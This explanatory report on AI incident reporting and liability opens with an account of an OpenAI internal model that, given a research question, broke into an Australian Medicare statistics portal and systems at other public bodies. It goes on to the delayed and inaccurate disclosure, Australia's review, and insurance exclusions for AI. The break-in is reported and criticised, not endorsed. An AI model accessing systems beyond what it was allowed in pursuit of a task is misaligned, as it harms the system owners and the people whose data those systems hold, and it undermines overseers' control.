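Logs are of little use if the people affected don't know to check them. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal model a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. When the model had trouble finding the answer, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also accessed systems at three other public bodies. OpenAI found no evidence that the models had reached individual patients' records.

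Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September.

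| Period | Length | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not recorded the break-in |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the agency |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | The agency found the email, confirmed the flaw and closed the portal |

For 88 days, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. A better inbox would have shortened that period by at most five days, while telling the agency as soon as OpenAI had recorded the break-in would have shortened it by 29. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary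 hearing in October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

The first notice was also unreliable. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (login details), and an official briefing for the minister repeated this eight days later. By 29 September, according to Anews, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed credentials. Early notices will often contain such mistakes, so the recipient has to check them, as Services Australia did by comparing its own logs with OpenAI's account. If the agency had kept logs for only 60 days, it would have lost the evidence about three weeks before the email arrived.

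Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for publication, for security reasons. Publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it could help criminals, which may justify a delay in telling the public but not in telling the owner.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans a law that would require frontier AI companies to report incidents rapidly and would create a regulator to enforce the requirement, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies have no such duty yet. The review only asks officials to consider reporting rules and gives no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

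### Keeping the investigation separate from blame

People who expect punishment have a reason to say little, so aviation separates safety investigations from lawsuits and prosecutions. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, looks for causes and recommends changes but doesn't decide who is liable. American law keeps the agency's conclusions out of damages suits, though lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports.

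The Australian review did not have this independence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog report, lists Services Australia among the participants, although the agency's handling of the email was at issue. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, so other agencies can't learn much from what went wrong. Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties under the new rules, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That protection would encourage early reports, but it should not also take away the victim's claim for compensation.

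Private companies face a similar conflict. Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026), a press release from a company that sells safety software, recommends separating routine safety learning from investigations of severe incidents. Lawyers would direct those investigations and restrict who can see the results. This protects the company in court but hides the incidents that other hospitals or developers most need to learn from. A law could require the company to share the basic facts while letting it keep its lawyers' advice confidential.

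### What insurers cover

Whether a liable party can pay often depends on its insurance. Until recently, many business policies didn't mention AI, so a claim involving AI might fall under the ordinary wording. Lawyers call this "silent AI" cover, and National Law Review's *Client Alert* reports that American insurers are withdrawing it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. One removes cover from general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. Another applies to claims over a company's products.

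*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no replacement cover from ordinary state-regulated insurers. By November, the exclusions were also spreading through policies for professional errors, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). But most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which leaves room for disputes after a loss (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026).

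The law firm Jones Day is more hopeful for policyholders, arguing in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that many older kinds of policy should still cover losses involving AI. For example, general or product liability insurance may cover a self-driving car's crash, and employment insurance may cover discrimination by a hiring tool. It is uncertain whether a generative AI exclusion would apply to a sepsis alarm. Arguably it wouldn't, because the alarm produces a score, not text, but the newsletter aicentral, in *The coverage gap*, reads the standard definition as broad enough to include automated decision-making tools. The insurer WR Berkley has proposed a wider exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would plainly include the alarm.

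Insurers can usually absorb one large loss. They worry more about a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects $10 million in claims a year. If the hospitals fail independently, a year with more than 20 claims should occur less than once in 500 years. If they all use one model and any fault hits every hospital at once, the expected cost is the same, but about once in a century the insurer owes $1 billion. Staged updates would reduce this risk, so an insurer has a reason to charge less when updates are staged.

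An insurance exclusion can also change who bears the loss after a court has divided it. Suppose the sepsis vendor's insurer refuses to pay, and the vendor has only $100,000. If each party owes only its own share, the injured patient recovers $400,000 of the $1,000,000. Under joint and several liability, the hospital group pays $900,000, although the court found it only 30 per cent at fault. The group should therefore ask for the vendor's policy wording, and check its own, before the alarm goes live.
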